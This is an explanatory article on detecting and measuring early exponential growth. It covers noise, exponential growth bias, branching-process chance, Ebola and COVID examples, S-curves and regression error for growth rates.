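# Forecasting from the first data of an exponential: why early growth looks like noise and when it can be extrapolated

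## Exponential growth and the questions early data must answer

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its present size. Twice as many infected people infect twice as many others each day, and a debt twice as large accrues twice the interest. Bacterial cultures, epidemics and the spread of many inventions follow this pattern for at least part of their history, as do economies over long stretches and several measures of progress in artificial intelligence. Forecasting from the first data of such a process means judging, from a few small and unsteady numbers, whether growth is under way and where it will lead. This is hard because each doubling adds as much as everything that came before it, so most of the noticeable growth comes late.

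In symbols, dx/dt = r·x, which has the solution x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time is (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r. An outbreak that starts with 10 cases and grows at a rate of 0.1 per day doubles every 6.9 days, reaching 164 cases after four weeks and almost 11,000 after ten. A rise of 10% from each day to the next corresponds to a slightly lower rate, r = ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per day, and a doubling time of 7.3 days. The difference between r and the percentage increase per period is small at low rates but widens quickly. A quantity that grows by 100% a year has an r of about 0.69 per year rather than 1.

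### The same series on two scales

On an ordinary, linear axis equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a log scale they stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the solution above gives ln x = ln x₀ + r·t, which is a straight line with slope r. The outbreak looks like this on the two kinds of chart:

| Day | Cases | Height on a linear axis | Height on a log axis that starts at 10 |
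|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 41 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 28 | 164 | 1.5% | 40% |
| 42 | 667 | 6% | 60% |
| 56 | 2,704 | 25% | 80% |
| 70 | 10,966 | 100% | 100% |

The first six weeks occupy the bottom 6% of the linear chart, and the curve seems to turn upward in the seventh, although its growth rate is the same every day. People often call this bend the "knee" and mistake it for the moment when growth began in earnest, but its position depends on where the chart ends. A curve with r = 0.1 passes a tenth of its final height 23 days before the last day plotted. If the chart ends on day 70, the curve appears to take off around day 47. If the same series is extended to day 140, the takeoff moves to day 117 and the curve looks flat at day 47. Anyone who plots the data up to the present will therefore see a knee in the recent past. On a log scale, however, a bend does reflect a change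 in the growth rate.

### Curves that resemble an exponential

Few real processes keep one growth rate for long, and scholars often dispute whether a given process is exponential at all. The review *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) mentions one such dispute, over the growth of big law firms. Four other curves are the usual alternatives. In the table below, each starts at 10 cases and gains about one case on the first day; *c*, *a*, *p*, *b* and *K* are constants.

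| Curve | Rule | Growth rate as x rises | Day 3 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = c | falls as c/x | 13.0 | 20 |
| Sub-exponential | dx/dt = a·x^p, with p between 0 and 1 | falls more slowly | 13.2 | 22 |
| Logistic | dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K) | starts near r, falls to zero at K | 13.4 | 27 |
| Exponential | dx/dt = r·x | constant | 13.5 | 27 |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b above 0 | rises | 14.3 | infinite |

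A manuscript that gains five pages a day grows linearly. Sub-exponential growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. With p = ½, the value used here, the quantity rises roughly as the square of time. The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. Its growth starts out exponential, slows after an inflection point at half the ceiling K, and levels off. With a ceiling of 1,000 cases, as in the table, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential on day 10.

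Hyperbolic growth speeds up as it proceeds, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. With b = 1 and the outbreak's starting values, that date is day 10. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the rule must fail by then. On day 3, all five curves are within 1.5 cases of one another, which is less than the ordinary error in counting cases. This is why the shape of a curve is much harder to establish than the fact that it is rising.

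### Two kinds of noise

How much error in the data matters depends on how the error scales. Additive noise is random error whose size does not depend on the level of the series, x, so the observation is y = x + ε. Multiplicative noise is random error proportional to the level, so y = x·(1 + ε). In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) say that modelers most commonly assume additive noise, and recommend considering multiplicative noise where the variance of the data grows with the mean.

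Suppose false positives shift the case count up or down by about 30. This additive error is larger than the count itself when there are 10 true cases, but negligible when there are 11,000. If clinics instead miscount by 20% at every stage, the noise is multiplicative, so the error is 2 cases at the start and 2,200 at the end. On a log scale, multiplicative noise scatters the points evenly along the whole line, while additive noise scatters them widely at the start and hardly at all later. Early data with additive noise can therefore look random even when the underlying growth is exponential.

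### How people misjudge exponentials by eye

People who extrapolate an exponential by intuition usually underestimate it, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiment in 1975. As Teichman and Zamir describe it, participants saw an air pollution index for five consecutive years, either as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 or as a graph. Some predicted the index five years later, and others estimated when it would reach 25,000 if nothing stopped it. In some conditions, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

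In Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, the series grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year and should reach 22,026. They measured how far people underestimated this growth by the share of the exponent they took into account, which was about 0.20 for most of those who saw numbers and only 0.04 for those who saw graphs. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 each year and gets an answer near 400.

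Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed". According to Teichman and Zamir, the objections are that the study's numbers did not follow a true exponential and that air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could assume some other trend. The second objection seems more serious, because a participant who expected pollution to level off by itself was making a forecast, possibly a sensible one, rather than an arithmetic mistake.

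The bias also appears in later experiments that avoid the ambiguity by stating the growth rate. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports one on the spread of disease. Participants told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, when the correct answer was 999,253, and nine in ten showed the bias. Among those given nearly the same information as a doubling time of three days, 67% showed the bias and the median answer was 256,000. Part of the problem, then, is how people compound a percentage. Teichman and Zamir cite a study in which about a third of participants multiplied the rate by the number of periods instead of compounding it. For the outbreak above, that method predicts 80 cases on day 70 instead of almost 11,000.

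People can also misjudge exponential growth when they read it from a graph. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, varying the underlying trend, the axis, the amount of noise and the way of answering. Participants extended linear trends accurately. They underestimated noisy exponentials, sometimes apparently mistaking them for quadratic curves, and did better without noise or on a log scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants each judged 20 epidemic graphs during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they too underestimated growth most on linear axes.

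But a log scale doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) underestimated growth on the linear scale and overestimated it on the log scale, and many misread the small tick marks between powers of ten as evenly spaced.

People can extrapolate exponential growth less accurately when they see more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same rise from 3 to 148 (along with some steeper ones) as three, five or seven numbers. Over the same span of years, those who saw seven numbers gave extrapolations about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers favor the explanation that people look at the differences between neighboring values, which shrink when the points are closer together. If so, switching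 from monthly to weekly reporting could make an outbreak seem to grow more slowly.

People forecast exponential growth better when the series is inverted so that it falls, such as square miles per person instead of population. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series, the best quarter of the answers matched the correct values. Bigger rewards for accuracy did not improve forecasts in the research that Teichman and Zamir review, and in one experiment people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the data is safer than judging by eye, though it corrects only errors of arithmetic.

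### Two errors, and an order for the questions

These experiments document one kind of error, dismissing a real exponential because its first values are small. Teichman and Zamir point out that when growth fills a closed space, as when duckweed spreads over a pond, people who underestimate the growth also overestimate how long they have before the space is full.

The opposite error is to extrapolate a temporary rise as if it would last. A small rise in early data may be chance, a short-lived wave or the start of lasting growth, and an exponential fitted to any of these will reach enormous values if extended far enough. Knowing about exponential growth bias doesn't prevent this error and may make it more likely, because a forecaster who has learned to distrust low forecasts can end up distrusting correct ones. For a given set of data, lowering the threshold for raising the alarm means fewer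 missed exponentials but more false alarms. Reducing both requires better evidence or better use of it.

It helps to ask four questions in order, because a mistake on an early one carries through to the later answers. The first is whether anything is growing, or whether noise alone could have produced the rise. The second is how fast it is growing, and how wide the margin of error on that rate is. The third is what shape the growth follows, since a series that has been straight on a log scale so far may still be the lower part of an S-curve. The fourth is whether growth has sped up, or whether the latest points only happen to lie above the old line.

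At that stage the forecaster has learned most of what the series can show, and next asks how often similar starts have lasted. This is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. The forecaster then decides how far ahead to project and how wide a range to give. The last question is when to act, and that decision can seldom wait for firm answers to the others. An outbreak that doubles every week will be sixteen times as large after four weeks spent collecting better data.

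## Why the start of an exponential is hard to see

Even good data may not show at first whether a new series is growing. A steady background can hide the first values, and whether a process with only a handful of cases continues or dies out depends on chance. Early totals also tend to consist of a few separate events, so they rise and fall instead of climbing smoothly.

### A background that swamps the signal

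Suppose a clinic sees an average of 100 patients with fever each week, with a standard deviation of 10. A new disease with the same symptoms arrives, causing one case in week 0, and the number of new cases doubles each week. The clinic can't tell these cases from the usual fevers and records only the total.

| Week | New disease | Expected total | New disease, in standard deviations | Rise in total since last week |
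|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 116 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 6 | 64 | 164 | 6.4 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 12.8 | 39% |

Through week 3, the disease adds fewer patients than the count normally varies by. By a common rule, a count is unusual once it is two standard deviations above average, which here means 20 extra patients. The disease adds that many early in the fifth week of growth, and less than two and a half weeks later it is as common as all the other fevers combined.

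A signal that starts at size x₀ and doubles every D reaches twice the noise's standard deviation s after D·log₂(2s/x₀), and reaches the background level B after D·log₂(B/x₀). The gap between the two dates is therefore D·log₂(B/(2s)), which doesn't depend on x₀. With B = 100 and s = 10, the gap is log₂ 5, or 2.3 doublings. A start ten times smaller delays both dates by 3.3 doublings and leaves the gap unchanged. The growth rate affects only how long the 2.3 doublings take, which is 16 days for a disease that doubles weekly and 2.3 years for a technology that doubles every year.

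Halving the noise adds exactly one doubling of warning. Pooling data can also add warning, but it can delay detection of a local outbreak. If fevers are independent events, their standard deviation s is about √B, so a network that records 10,000 fevers a week has an s of 100 and gets 5.6 doublings of warning before the new disease matches the background. If the disease begins in one town, it becomes detectable in the network's data at 200 cases, whereas the town's own clinic would have detected it at 20.

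Raising the detection threshold similarly reduces false alarms but delays detection. With normally distributed noise, 2.3% of weeks exceed a threshold of two standard deviations by chance, so a year of weekly counts has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of three standard deviations reduces that chance to 7% and delays detection by log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings. For a disease that doubles weekly, the delay is four days, which seems acceptable unless those days are very important.

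A background also distorts the shape of the curve. If the disease count x grows at rate r on top of a background B, the total grows at a rate of r·x/(B + x). This rate starts near zero, reaches half of r when the disease equals the background, and then approaches r. On a log scale the total therefore bends upward as if growth were speeding up, although the disease has doubled every week from the beginning. The bend reflects a change in the total's growth rate, but the growth rate of the process of interest may not have changed. Subtracting the background removes the distortion if its level is known.

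In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, health officials and their partners in Guinea took nearly three months to identify the virus. The World Health Organization's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015) lists "background noise from endemic infectious diseases" among the causes. The first symptoms of malaria are indistinguishable from those of Ebola, cholera was also endemic, and Sierra Leone had the world's highest recorded incidence of Lassa fever, another viral hemorrhagic fever. Counting only laboratory-confirmed cases removes nearly all of this background, but doctors order a test only for a disease they suspect, and West Africa's clinicians had never managed an Ebola case.

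### Most of the evidence arrives in the last doubling

When noise is additive, combining many weak readings does little to reveal an exponential sooner. If the errors are independent, a reading whose signal is x contributes evidence proportional to x²/s², and the contributions add up. (Sharp and colleagues state this additive rule for the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can fix a parameter.) With one reading per doubling, the signals from the latest reading backward are x, x/2, x/4 and so on. Their squares sum to x²·(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 4/3·x², so the latest reading supplies three quarters of the evidence and the last two together supply fifteen sixteenths.

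In the clinic's data, the squared signals up to week 5 add up to 13.65, and week 5 alone accounts for 10.24. An analyst who knew the doubling time and weighted every reading ideally would get a combined signal of √13.65, or 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 from the latest count alone. That would bring detection forward by a fifth of a doubling time. Taking readings four times as often, with independent errors, brings it forward by less than one doubling time. Even these figures overstate the value of the early data, because they assume that the analyst knows the background exactly.

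With multiplicative noise, each reading has the same error on a log scale, so the last of ten doublings supplies only a tenth of the evidence that growth is occurring. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that additive noise is more likely than multiplicative noise to spoil early estimates of the ratio of an S-curve's slope to its level, which a forecaster needs to see whether growth is slowing. Ten years of data on a quantity that was undetectable for the first nine may therefore be little more useful than the final year's data alone.

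### Chance while there are only a few cases

A small outbreak is unpredictable even when the case counts have no measurement error. The standard model is a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new cases. Epidemiologists call the average of this number the reproduction number, R. When R = 1.5, outbreaks grow by half each generation on average, but many never grow at all.

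Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, explain how to calculate the probability q that a line started by one case eventually dies out. The first case may infect nobody. It may infect one person whose own line dies out, which has probability q, or two people whose lines both die out, which has probability q², and so on. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of infecting nobody, one person and two people, then

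q = p₀ + p₁·q + p₂·q² + …

The probability q that an outbreak starting from one case dies out depends on how unevenly people transmit the disease. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, so that cases differ only by luck, then q = e^(−R(1−q)), which gives q = 0.42 for R = 1.5. Under a geometric distribution with the same mean, which is more uneven, q is 1/R, or 0.67. There, 40% of infected people infect nobody, compared with 22% under the Poisson distribution, and a few infect many.

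Lines that die out usually do so quickly. In the Poisson case, 22% of all lines end within one generation, 31% within two, and 42% eventually. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* models the delay before a major outbreak as the wait for the first imported infection whose line survives. With q = 0.67, an average of two lines fail before one lasts, so a country that imports one infection a month waits three months on average. On a chart, the failed lines appear as small rises that fade. They had the same reproduction number as the line that eventually lasted, so their disappearance is weak evidence that the disease can't spread.

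A small outbreak that grows is only moderate evidence that the disease can spread exponentially. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 0.8, a chain of infections starting from one case is certain to die out, but 12% of such chains reach ten cases in total first. With R = 1.5, 60% do. Seeing ten cases therefore multiplies the odds of R = 1.5 over R = 0.8 by about five, and whether that makes R = 1.5 probable depends on the odds beforehand.

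Extinction quickly becomes less likely as cases accumulate, because all the current lines must fail for the outbreak to end. With 20 infectious people at once, the probability of extinction is 0.67²⁰, or about 0.0003, even in the geometric case. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* uses 20 concurrent cases as the mark at which an epidemic has gathered momentum. Before then, in the paper's words, it may "hover around a handful of cases". *Probability of Extinction and Peak Time for Multi-Type Epidemics*, which models new variants of the COVID-19 virus, also requires the standard deviation across possible outbreaks to be growing in proportion to the mean before an outbreak counts as established. From then on, early luck in effect shifts the growth curve earlier or later by a fixed amount of time.

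### Equal growth rates, different dates

A simple birth-death process shows how large that head start can be. Each individual produces new ones at rate b and dies at rate d, so the growth rate is r = b − d. *Cancer recurrence times from a branching process model* (Avanzini and Antal, 2019) applies this process to the secondary tumors that a cancer seeds around the body. Each new tumor starts from one cell and dies out with probability d/b, and the paper derives how long the surviving tumors take to reach a detectable size.

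After its first few generations, a surviving line has a size of about W·e^(rt). Here W is a random factor that sums up the luck of the first births and deaths, and in this process it has an exponential distribution. The line reaches size M at the time T when W·e^(rT) = M, which gives

T = (ln M − ln W)/r.

M and r are the same for every line, so all the scatter in T comes from ln W. Because W is exponentially distributed, ln W has a standard deviation of π/√6, or about 1.28, whatever the mean of W. The standard deviation of T is therefore 1.28/r, or 1.85 doubling times, since one doubling time is 0.69/r.

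That result doesn't depend on M, so the early luck does not average out as the line grows. If many outbreaks all grow at 0.1 per day, doubling every 6.9 days, the dates on which they reach 10,000 cases have a standard deviation of about 13 days. On any one day, the middle 90% of them differ in size by a factor of up to 58, equivalent to 41 days of growth. Two countries can therefore be more than a month apart in the same epidemic without either having controlled it better. The dates vary less when several lines survive from the start, and with ten lines their standard deviation falls to about 0.32/r.

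The distribution also has a long tail on the late side. In 10,000 outbreaks simulated by Czuppon and colleagues, some stayed small for a long time before growing. They applied their model to the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, first found in a British sample taken on 20 September 2020. They assumed that testing caught a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of samples, so only about 1% of infections could reveal the variant. With R = 1.5, the first infection came an average of 46 days before the first detection, with a standard deviation of 19.5 days. By the time it was detected, the variant had infected 159 people on average, and more than 476 in 5% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty about the date of the first infection came from chance in who was sampled and when, rather than from chance in how the outbreak grew.

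### Why survivors seem to start fast

Lines that survive tend to be those that grew unusually fast at first. Biologists call this the "push of the past". In *History is written by the victors*, Budd and Mann (2018) derive it for clades, which are groups of species with a common ancestor. They treat a species splitting as a birth and a species going extinct as a death.

Let s be the probability that a line survives to the present. If the line splits in its first moments, the probability that at least one branch survives is 1 − (1 − s)², or s·(2 − s), which is 2 − s times the probability for a line that has not split. Early splits are more common among surviving lines by that factor, so survivors initially split at a rate of b·(2 − s). This is also their initial growth rate, because a death that early would have ended the line. When s is small, growth therefore starts at nearly 2b and falls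 toward its long-run rate of b − d, even though b and d never change.

Budd and Mann work through an example with 0.5107 births and 0.5 deaths per species per million years. The long-run growth rate is 0.0107, but surviving clades start at about 1, almost a hundred times faster. Steady growth at 0.0107 would turn one species into 210 after 500 million years. Only 2.1% of clades last that long, so for the average over all clades to be 210, the survivors must average 210/0.021, or 10,000 species. The early rate varies a great deal between clades, with a 95% range from zero to about 3 over the first million years.

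In the epidemic model of Czuppon and colleagues, transmission at the start of a surviving outbreak is also 2 − s times its long-run level, where s is the probability that an outbreak survives. With R = 1.5 and Poisson transmission, the first case in a surviving outbreak infects 2.1 people on average. Estimates of R from the first cases of known epidemics are therefore too high, though the bias fades as the outbreak grows.

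When growth later returns to its normal rate, it can look like a real slowdown. Pennell, Sarver and Harmon (2012), in *Trees of Unusual Size*, tested common methods of detecting changes in the rate at which species form. When extinction was low, every method could find a false early burst in clades that were unusually large for their constant rates. A forecaster who studies the early years of famous technologies faces the same bias, because those technologies became famous by succeeding. An outbreak that attracts notice by reaching ten cases is subject to a milder form of this bias.

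### Early totals are made of a few lumps

The models so far let every case spread in the same way, but real totals often grow in larger units, such as outbreaks in separate towns. Suppose each local wave brings 5, 10 and 5 new cases in successive weeks and then dies. The number of waves that begin doubles every four weeks, with the starts spread over each period:

| Weeks | Local waves that begin | New cases in each week | Four-week total |
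|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 5, 10, 5, 0 | 20 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 5, 10, 10, 10 | 35 |
| 9–12 | 4 | 10, 15, 20, 20 | 65 |
| 13–16 | 8 | 25, 35, 40, 40 | 140 |
| 17–20 | 16 | 50, 70, 80, 80 | 280 |

In week 4 the outbreak appears to be over. Week 9 has as many new cases as week 2, and someone who saw only the totals could reasonably call the series flat. By week 20 the four-week totals are doubling, though no single wave has exceeded 10 cases a week. When waves of equal size start at random, the total varies by roughly 1/√n of its level, where n is the number of waves under way, so this variation is as large as the total with one wave and about a tenth of it with a hundred.

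Ebola in Liberia followed a similar course. The country had reported 21 confirmed, probable and suspected cases by 7 April 2014, according to WHO's *Liberia* (2015). At the end of May it had reported no new cases since 9 April, more than twice the disease's maximum incubation period of 21 days. The total then grew roughly 39-fold in ten weeks, from 51 at the end of June to nearly 2,000 on 8 September. The earlier lull was partly due to undetected cases. Investigators later found that the disease had been spreading for at least several weeks before anyone noticed the first new cases in Monrovia, the capital.

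Officials in neighboring Guinea were also encouraged by the lull. On 19 May the health minister told the World Health Assembly that field investigations were "yielding very encouraging results" and that five of the country's six centers of intense transmission were coming under control. By July, a second major wave was under way in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone (WHO, 2015). The minister may well have been right about the five centers, but the epidemic's future depended on how many new places it would reach.

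Case counts by district support this reading. In *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic…* (2015), Chowell, Viboud and colleagues analyzed weekly reports from places with at least 100 cases. Local outbreaks happened at different times and grew more slowly than an exponential, often roughly as the square of time. National totals still had periods of approximately exponential growth, partly because the virus kept reaching new districts, one every 10 to 13 days on average in each country. Those intervals varied about as much as they would if arrivals were purely random, with standard deviations slightly larger than the averages, so we would expect irregular ripples in the national totals.

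Forecasters couldn't see this pattern at the time because the district data became public only in November 2014, after the main surge (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*). When a breakdown is available, it can show growth that isn't visible in the total. In the table above, the number of waves is already doubling in weeks 5 to 8, while the weekly count never rises above its earlier peak of 10.

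### Exponentials built from S-curves

Technologies can grow in the same way, except that each wave leaves a lasting gain. A single technique improves along an S-curve and levels off, and a successor with a higher ceiling replaces it. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of roughly exponential progress in computing as "the superposition of multiple S-curve trajectories".

Such a sum can grow exponentially on average if a new wave starts every τ years and each has g times the ceiling of the one before. Each wave then repeats the previous one τ years later, at g times the height, so in a long sequence the total grows by a factor of g every τ years. The trend has a doubling time of τ/log₂ g, and the total ripples around it with period τ.

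Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, used data from Fairchild and Intel and found six such waves in the number of transistors per square millimeter on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. The waves had midpoints in about 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Burg and Ausubel connect the first with the planar transistor and the last, more tentatively, with lithography using deep ultraviolet lasers. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

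Tenfold growth in six years means a doubling time of 22 months. Over a full nine-year cycle, including the flat years, the doubling time is 33 months, which is also what Burg and Ausubel got by fitting a single exponential to the data from 1973 on. Extrapolating from only the steep years would predict that density rises about 32,000-fold over three cycles, but it actually rises 1,000-fold. Someone who saw only the flat years would conclude that progress had ended.

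The six-wave model fits better than exponential growth with one change of rate, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The exact number of waves is less certain. The model has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly values, and a record of each year's densest chip can stay flat because no denser one went on sale. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones, so the count also depends on how finely the curve is divided.

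Technologies can also multiply one another's effects. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies this idea to an AI model's time horizon, which the evaluator METR defines as how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and a later one for training in step-by-step reasoning. On a log scale a product becomes a sum, so the components' growth rates add up. If the components start with equal growth rates, the total growth rate drops by the same amount each time one levels off. A product of S-curves can therefore look exponential for a while, but its growth gradually slows unless new components start contributing as fast as old ones level off.

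## Measuring the growth rate and its margin of error

Once a series has risen well above its background, its growth rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its values against time. A spreadsheet can fit the line in seconds, so most of the work is deciding which data to use and how far to trust the result. A sensible order is to choose what to count, check that the counting method hasn't changed, plot the series on a log scale, choose a noise model, fit the line, and then examine how the data deviate from it.

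For example, suppose a clinic records 3, 5, 2, 6, 7, 5, 11 and 12 new cases of a disease in eight consecutive weeks. On a log scale the points rise unevenly, and a line fitted to them gives an r of about 0.20 per week.

### What to count, and over which weeks

Epidemiologists usually estimate r by fitting an exponential to the cumulative number of infections, according to *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020). This can badly overestimate r. A line fitted to the logarithms of the clinic's running totals (3, 8, 10, 16, 23, 28, 39 and 51) gives an r of 0.37, nearly double the rate in the new cases, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.45. A running total that starts from zero climbs steeply on a log scale even if new cases hold steady, as in 5, 10, 15. Successive totals also share most of their cases, so their errors are not independent and the fit looks more precise than it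 is.

*Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early study of the pandemic, calculates a doubling time from the cumulative size q of the epidemic at two dates:

T = (t₂ − t₁)·ln 2 / ln(q₂/q₁).

The formula gives 1.7 weeks for the clinic's first and last running totals, and 3.5 weeks for its first and last weekly counts. The second result agrees with the fitted line, but this is partly luck, because the formula uses only two values and noise in either one directly affects the result. If the last weekly count had been 8 instead of 12, the formula would have given 4.9 weeks.

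The estimate also depends on which date an analyst assigns to each case. Dates of first symptoms follow the disease more closely than dates of report, but counts for the latest days are then too low because some patients have yet to see a doctor or get a test result. Li, Guan and colleagues (2020) plotted the first 425 confirmed COVID-19 cases in Wuhan by date of onset and attributed the curve's fall after January 8 to delays in diagnosis. An analyst can leave out the affected days or estimate how many of their cases are yet to be reported.

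The choice of starting week can change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of method. Starting the clinic's series in week 1, 2, 3 or 4 gives growth rates of 0.20, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.18. The highest rate comes from starting in week 3, when the count was lowest. People can be tempted to choose such a starting point, including when they measure AI progress. Choosing the window by a rule that doesn't depend on the values is safer.

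Growth stops being exponential when the disease begins to run out of people to infect. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* mentions a rule of thumb that growth stays exponential until the cumulative number of infections reaches the square root of the population. For Wuhan, a city of 11 million, that is about 3,300 people. The rule seems very cautious, since only 0.03% of the city would have been infected by then.

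### When the way of counting changes

Suppose the clinic finds a share p of the true cases x, so that it records y = p·x. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln p + ln x, and therefore

growth rate of y = growth rate of x + growth rate of p.

A constant p doesn't affect the measured growth rate r, even if the clinic misses nine cases in ten. If p rises steadily by a factor of k over a time T, the measured rate is too high by (ln k)/T. A steady doubling of p between the first and last of the eight weeks would add 0.10 per week, half the growth rate the clinic measured. A sudden doubling after week 4, perhaps because a new test arrived, would add 0.13 per week.

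An analyst who knows when the change happened can let the fitted line jump at that date and estimate the slope from the growth before and after it. In a short series, this makes the estimate much less certain. With a jump allowed after week 4, the clinic's estimate only falls from 0.20 to 0.18, but its 95% interval widens to −0.17 to 0.53. That interval includes zero, so the eight weeks of data no longer establish growth. Measuring the size of the jump separately is much better, for instance by applying the old and new tests to the same patients for a few weeks. A second series that the change didn't affect, such as hospital admissions, can also serve as a check.

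### Choosing a noise model

Log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms by least squares, gives every point the same weight. Equal weighting is right when noise is multiplicative, because each point then has the same scatter on a log scale. The noise in prices, speeds and transistor densities is often roughly multiplicative.

Small counts of separate events are much noisier on a log scale than large ones. If cases occur independently, a count with mean μ follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance is also μ, so its scatter on that scale is about 1/√μ. Real counts usually vary more than this, because infections come in clusters and offices process reports in batches. The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation. In its common form, the variance is μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more clustering. The table compares both distributions with 20%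 errors, using k = 10 for the negative binomial.

| Noise model | Variance of a count | Scatter on a log scale, μ = 4 | Scatter on a log scale, μ = 400 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | μ | 0.50 | 0.05 | Poisson regression |
| Negative binomial | μ + μ²/10 | 0.59 | 0.32 | Negative binomial regression |
| Multiplicative | (0.2·μ)² | 0.20 | 0.20 | Log-linear regression |

Both count models have mean x₀·e^(rt) and are fitted by finding the values of x₀ and r that make the observed counts most probable. They are a better choice than log-linear regression when counts are below about 20, and the only convenient one when some counts are zero, since zero has no logarithm. People often get around zeros by adding 1 to every count before taking logs, but this flattens the slope. In the clinic's data, which have no zeros, it lowers r from 0.20 to 0.17. Once counts are in the hundreds, Poisson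 noise is usually small compared with other errors, and log-linear regression works well.

The negative binomial is the safer default of the two count models. *Transmission potential of mpox in mainland China, June-July 2023* uses it to estimate r from the first weeks of an outbreak, citing possible errors in processing the cases. The main danger of the Poisson model is false precision, the subject of *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*. When the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean, a Poisson model reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of the square root of that multiple. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulate epidemics with a variance 6 or 11 times the mean, which would make the Poisson standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.4 or 3.3.

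### The standard error of the slope

The standard error of r shows how much the estimate would vary if the noise were drawn afresh. For log-linear regression it has a simple formula. Let yᵢ be the logarithm of the value at time tᵢ, and suppose that yᵢ = a + r·tᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error. The least-squares estimate of the slope is

r̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average time. Substituting for yᵢ shows that r̂ equals the true r plus a weighted sum of the errors, Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². If the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation s, the variance of that sum is s²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For n equally spaced points, with t = 1, 2, …, n, the denominator is n(n² − 1)/12. Hence

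standard error of r̂ = s·√(12/(n(n² − 1))).

The analyst rarely knows s in advance, so estimates it from the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted line. The estimate of s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2. With few points this estimate is uncertain, so a 95% interval must extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side. For eight points it extends 2.45 standard errors, a value from Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

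The margin of error depends strongly on the number of weeks of data. In the next table, r and s stay at the clinic's values of 0.197 and 0.39, and only the number of weeks changes.

| Weeks of data | Standard error | 95% interval for r | Doubling time in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.176 | −0.56 to 0.96 | growth not established |
| 6 | 0.094 | −0.06 to 0.46 | growth not established |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 2.0 to 14 |
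| 12 | 0.033 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 2.6 to 5.6 |
| 16 | 0.021 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 2.9 to 4.6 |

Sharp and colleagues list more observations, less noise and outside knowledge as remedies when data can't determine a parameter. The formula can be used to calculate how much the first two help. Halving the noise halves the standard error. Doubling the length of the series at the same frequency divides the standard error by about 2.8, because the extra points also lie further from the middle, where they affect the estimated slope more. Taking twice as many readings over the same period divides it by only 1.4.

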